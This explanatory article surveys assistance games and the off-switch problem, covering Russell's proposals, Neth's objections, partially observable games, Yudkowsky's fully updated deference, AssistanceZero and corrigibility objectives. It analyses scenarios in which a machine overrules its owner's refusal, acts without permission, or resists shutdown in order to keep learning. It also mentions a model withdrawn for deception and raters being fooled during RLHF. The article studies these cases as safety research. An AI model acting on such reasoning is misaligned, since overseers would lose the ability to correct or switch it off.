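Russell argues that a robot unsure about almost everything people want can still fetch coffee, because the request is evidence about their preferences. It suggests that coffee is worth more to the person than the robot had assumed, other things being equal, but not that it is worth more than the safety of the other customers. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that what people ask for is evidence of what they want but "not ground truth", and he gives the same answer to the King Midas problem.

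The robot doesn't need to know how much people value everything else in the café, as long as it leaves those things as they are. It also has less reason to gather resources. The original coffee robot could take a banknote from its owner's wallet without doing any worse on its objective, but in an assistance game the owner's loss reduces the robot's own payoff.

Russell also argues that leaving things alone is usually good. People have made the world roughly what it is by acting on their preferences, so its present state is evidence of what they prefer. The tables in a café, for example, stand where someone wanted them. An exception is the increased concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which human choices caused but hardly anyone wanted.

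Suppose people ask a machine to bring carbon dioxide back down, and the fastest plan would turn the sky orange. A machine whose fixed objective counts only carbon dioxide goes ahead. A machine with an uncertain objective allows for the possibility that people care about the sky's colour. If removing the gas is worth 100, and an orange sky is equally likely to be worth 0 or −200, going ahead has an expected utility of 0, the average of 100 and −100. Asking first has an expected utility of 50, because people will accept the plan half the time, which is worth 100, and otherwise refuse it, which is worth 0.

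If a slower plan worth 80 would keep the sky blue, the machine should prefer it to the plan that turns the sky orange. It would do better still to ask whether people mind an orange sky and use the slower plan only if they do, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90. The machine can work this out without knowing what colour people like the sky to be. But it has to recognise that they might care, because if its prior gave no weight to the harm, it would make the same decision as a machine with the fixed objective.

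Russell calls this behaviour "minimally invasive". He adds that even a machine that knew nothing about human preferences would take actions that give people more options, since people can use those options however they prefer.

### Russell's objection to perfect alignment

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, meaning that its behaviour did not match what people wanted. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his remarks, he said he had first used the term "alignment" for machine goals in 2014 and now regretted it. He said people had come to believe that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly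 what they want, which he called unattainable.

His own proposal doesn't need such a machine. In the off-switch game, the robot would lose its incentive to defer if it knew U exactly, or falsely believed that it did. Russell told Skeptic that he had come to see a machine's uncertainty about human objectives as permanent. In the October remarks reported by InternetUA, he likewise rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run. He also called for governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft.

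## When an uncertain machine would still refuse to defer, and whether one can be built

The hotel assistant asks before booking because it expects a truthful answer. Neth considers an assistant that cannot be sure of getting one. The assistant might mishear its owner, and the owner might lie, answer strategically or be wrong about what they want.

### Misleading answers

Suppose the answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever the booking is worth. A wanted booking now goes ahead only if the answer is right, and an unwanted one goes ahead if the answer is wrong. In the confident case (a 90% chance of gaining 45 on average and a 10% chance of losing 5), asking is therefore worth

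0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is still worth 40, so the assistant stops asking once ε passes about 1.2%. In the less certain case, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking at once is worth 10, so the limit is about 31%. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, an assistant that is confident enough will not ask.

Almost all the damage in the confident case comes from refusals of bookings that the owner would have liked. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the robot separate estimates of how often people misjudge good actions and bad ones. On its formula, asking beats acting when correct refusals prevent more harm than mistaken refusals lose in benefit. An owner who often approved bad bookings but never refused a good one would still be worth asking, while the robot has most reason to bypass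 people who press the switch too readily.

The 1.2% limit also depends on Neth's assumption that mistakes are equally likely whatever is at stake. If mistakes instead follow the formula of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, the owner can be wrong about 8% of the time before the confident assistant stops asking.

Good's theorem still holds in Neth's example, so an assistant that was free to ignore the owner's answer would lose nothing by hearing it. But with ε at 2%, it would book the room regardless of the answer. After a refusal, it would assign an 84% probability to the owner not wanting the room, yet booking would still be worth about 2.8 because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Deferring rules out booking after a refusal, so its expected value before the owner answers is only 39.7. A machine can therefore have a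 reason to learn from a person without having a reason to obey them.

Neth accepts that a machine with a reasonable prior is right to overrule an unreliable answer, but a machine with a strange prior would overrule people by the same reasoning. Russell's proposal was meant to spare designers from writing down the correct objective, and Neth thinks the correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down. If the plan is irreversible, like turning the sky orange, one refusal to defer could be enough for a catastrophe.

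Designers could program the machine to assume that people always answer truthfully. Neth doubts that anyone would deploy such a machine for important work, since it would be bad at tasks that require an accurate picture of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Neth also questions whether real machines will always value information. Good's theorem assumes that an agent is certain it will revise its probabilities correctly, but computing those revisions exactly is intractable in general. If the agent has any doubt that it will revise correctly, there is some situation in which it does better to refuse free information. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, as a cautious designer might want, can also prefer not to learn, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

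### When the machine knows something the person does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, drops this assumption.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The machine has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the machine knows which kind it has. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

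| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the machine always waits for permission. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. The expected payoff is 1.

The machine and the person can do better if the machine runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the machine asks, the person agrees only on version 2.0, so asking is worth 2.5 on average. The plan's expected payoff is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 7/4, the highest possible without further communication. The machine therefore runs legacy code without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing.

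One remedy is for the machine to tell the person which code it has. The person could then allow only the code that works, for an expected payoff of 2, and the machine would never need to act alone. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can report everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always waits. But partial communication can make the machine wait less often. In one of their examples, a machine that always waits almost never does so once it is allowed one extra message.

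Giving the person more information can also make the machine defer less. One variant of the game has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code, A and B. Running type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on the three versions, and running type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine to always wait, which yields 1 on average. If the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the machine to run type A at once and wait only with type B, which yields 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting. Under this plan, the person can infer from the machine's waiting that the code is type B, and so can safely say yes on version 1.1.

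In these games, the person gets a higher payoff when the machine acts alone. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so the loss of control could still matter. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also prove that a machine that observes everything the person observes never needs to wait. A machine that had also learned the person's preferences would be in this position.

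### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem and includes a short exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

In its example, a machine believes that people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer tries to switch it off. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two possibilities. Suppose the right item is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so guessing is worth 0.5 on average. If people would achieve 0.7 by themselves after switching the machine off, letting them do so is better than guessing. But the machine could also resist, find out which item people want,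 and make it, which is worth 1.

The off-switch game leaves out this plan because it ends after one decision. A machine that plans further ahead has a reason to protect itself before it has finished learning. Once it is sure people would approve of its plans, it no longer has to allow for their objections, so it also regains the coffee robot's reason to gather resources.

People lose little when a machine stops deferring if it has learned their preferences correctly. The danger is that it has learned the wrong ones and people can no longer switch it off. Russell replied that "keep observing" is an action, so the machine should propose it first, like any other action, unless it is certain that people would allow it. He saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it uses scarce resources or blocks the train tracks, the machine cannot be certain and should ask.

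Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking well before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty. It then acts on the average of the objectives it still considers possible, much as if its objective were fixed.

Russell also replied that a machine could become certain that people want paperclips only if its prior gave zero probability to everything else. He would start from a weak prior and let evidence narrow it. Even if the prior did exclude people's true preferences, he added, a machine that secured 99.9% of the achievable value would probably still serve people far better than their own efforts. But he measures the error here by how much value is lost, and a small error in an objective can lose much more than 0.1%, as in his own argument about a self-driving car whose objective leaves out safety.

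Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full list of them. But he expected that any rule people now know how to write would settle on something far from what they want. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needs to switch off, which is different from a machine that lets people switch it off. If the programmers had left out a line of code, the machine would not let them add it.

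### Wrong models of people

A prior that excludes nothing does not settle the dispute in Russell's favour, because the machine may still misread the evidence if it has the wrong model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The robot knows the person wants one of two shapes. The first requires the next block to go at the side, while the second allows it at the side or on top.

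Suppose the person wants the first shape, and the robot gives that shape a probability of 25%. The person places a block at the side. The robot assumes that people choose blocks as if they were building alone, so it expects someone who wants the first shape to make this move every time, and someone who wants the second to make it half the time. Its probability for the first shape rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%. The second shape is still more probable, so the robot completes it. It would also have completed the second shape if the person had placed the block on top. The person therefore has no way to correct the robot in time, even though the robot never ruled out the first shape.

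The remedy is for the robot to assume that people choose moves partly to show what they want. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side indicates that the person wants the first shape. This works as long as the robot's assumption is true or close enough.

Neth cites Milli and colleagues (2017) and Carey (2018) for other cases where a machine fails to defer because its model is wrong. Milli and colleagues also argue that a machine should not always defer to people who behave irrationally. According to Garber and colleagues, Carey examined what happens when the person and the machine are not assumed to have exactly the same payoff.

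The machine may also be wrong about the form of human preferences. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that assistance games assume people have a utility function, which ranks every outcome on one scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, even a prior that gives some probability to every utility function leaves out people's actual preferences.

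### A building assistant in Minecraft

Astral Codex Ten also reported a more practical objection, that nobody knew how to give a modern AI system this kind of uncertainty. Developers train these systems by rewarding good results, and the training has no obvious place for a set of probabilities over human preferences. Russell replied that the objection applied only to systems built entirely from deep learning, and mentioned AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go and chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations.

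*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, 2025) later adapted AlphaZero to an assistance game. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each position in the 11 × 10 × 10 grid can hold one of ten block types (counting air), so there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the building and lose a point for each wrong one.

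A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this game. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the program uses these estimates to simulate sequences of moves and choose a good one.

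Training also required a simulated person. To choose one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared eight models with the recordings. Models that only pursued the goal built much faster than people and predicted their moves badly. Models that only imitated people built too slowly because small errors accumulated. The chosen model combined imitation with planning and had completed 75% of a house after ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

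With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones itself.

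These results show that a machine can act usefully while uncertain among an enormous number of goals. They are weaker evidence about deference, because the game has no off switch and the closest thing to a correction is removing blocks. The assistant also had a large advantage over a machine in the wider world. It trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, so its prior was roughly right, and the rule for scoring a finished house was exact. Yudkowsky had already granted in 2022 that developers can train systems to pursue precise goals in well-defined environments.

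A designer could easily lose the benefit of a shared payoff. In one failed experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

### Faster algorithms

Even small assistance games can be hard to solve exactly. With ten possible preferences, ten actions for the person and ten for the machine, there are 10^20 joint plans. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a person and a machine play repeatedly.

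Over many rounds, their algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed joint plan would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false, but particular games may allow much better results. For one class of games, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the robot can identify the goal after a single move and then play optimally.

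The guarantee holds only if both players follow the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, and real people may not. It allows preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the machine does, so it does not cover a machine that changes what people want. Russell worries that social media algorithms already do this.

### Training from human feedback

Developers of language models usually learn the objective from people too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted scores. But these scores usually come from a single learned reward, which the further training treats as given. In Russell's terms this is still the standard model, with an objective that comes from data instead of a programmer.

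Laidlaw and colleagues see two disadvantages in training a model on human ratings of its answers. The model can earn a high score by fooling the raters, and scoring one answer at a time discourages it from asking what the user meant. Raters can still reward a model for asking a clarifying question or stopping when told to. But a model trained this way has no built-in reason to treat an order to stop as evidence about its objective.

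Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models through assistance games. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. A coding assistant could face hidden tests, which would give it a reason to fix bugs that the user had not noticed. They have not yet tried this. They also did not compare AssistanceZero with full training from human feedback, which is hard to apply to their game. The imitator they compared it with corresponds only to the first stage of that training.

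### Deference without uncertainty

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) also rejects a single learned reward and instead gives the machine five separate objectives. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. Deference comes from the objectives' weights rather than from uncertainty, since no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

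This is possible because the task reward has a limit. In the file-deletion game, payoffs run from −5 to 5, so acting without permission can gain at most 10. If waiting scores 1 for deference and acting alone scores −1, weighting deference more than five times as heavily as the task is enough to make the machine wait, ignoring the other objectives. It would wait even when acting alone has a higher expected payoff. Nayebi also lets the machine send truthful messages, and it could raise the payoff from 1 to 2 by telling the person which code it has.

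Nayebi's machine would wait for permission however confident it was and however often the person made mistakes. It therefore avoids Neth's problem with the prior, but a car built this way would also let a toddler stop it on the way to preschool. Nayebi also proves a version of the result for tasks with many steps, in which the machine learns its objectives imperfectly. The probability of a safety failure then stays within a limit that depends on the errors. Developers would still have to teach the machine what counts as deferring or as keeping the switch usable, in situations that the training data may not cover. Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes that they switch the machine off whenever they should expect its action to be worse than stopping.
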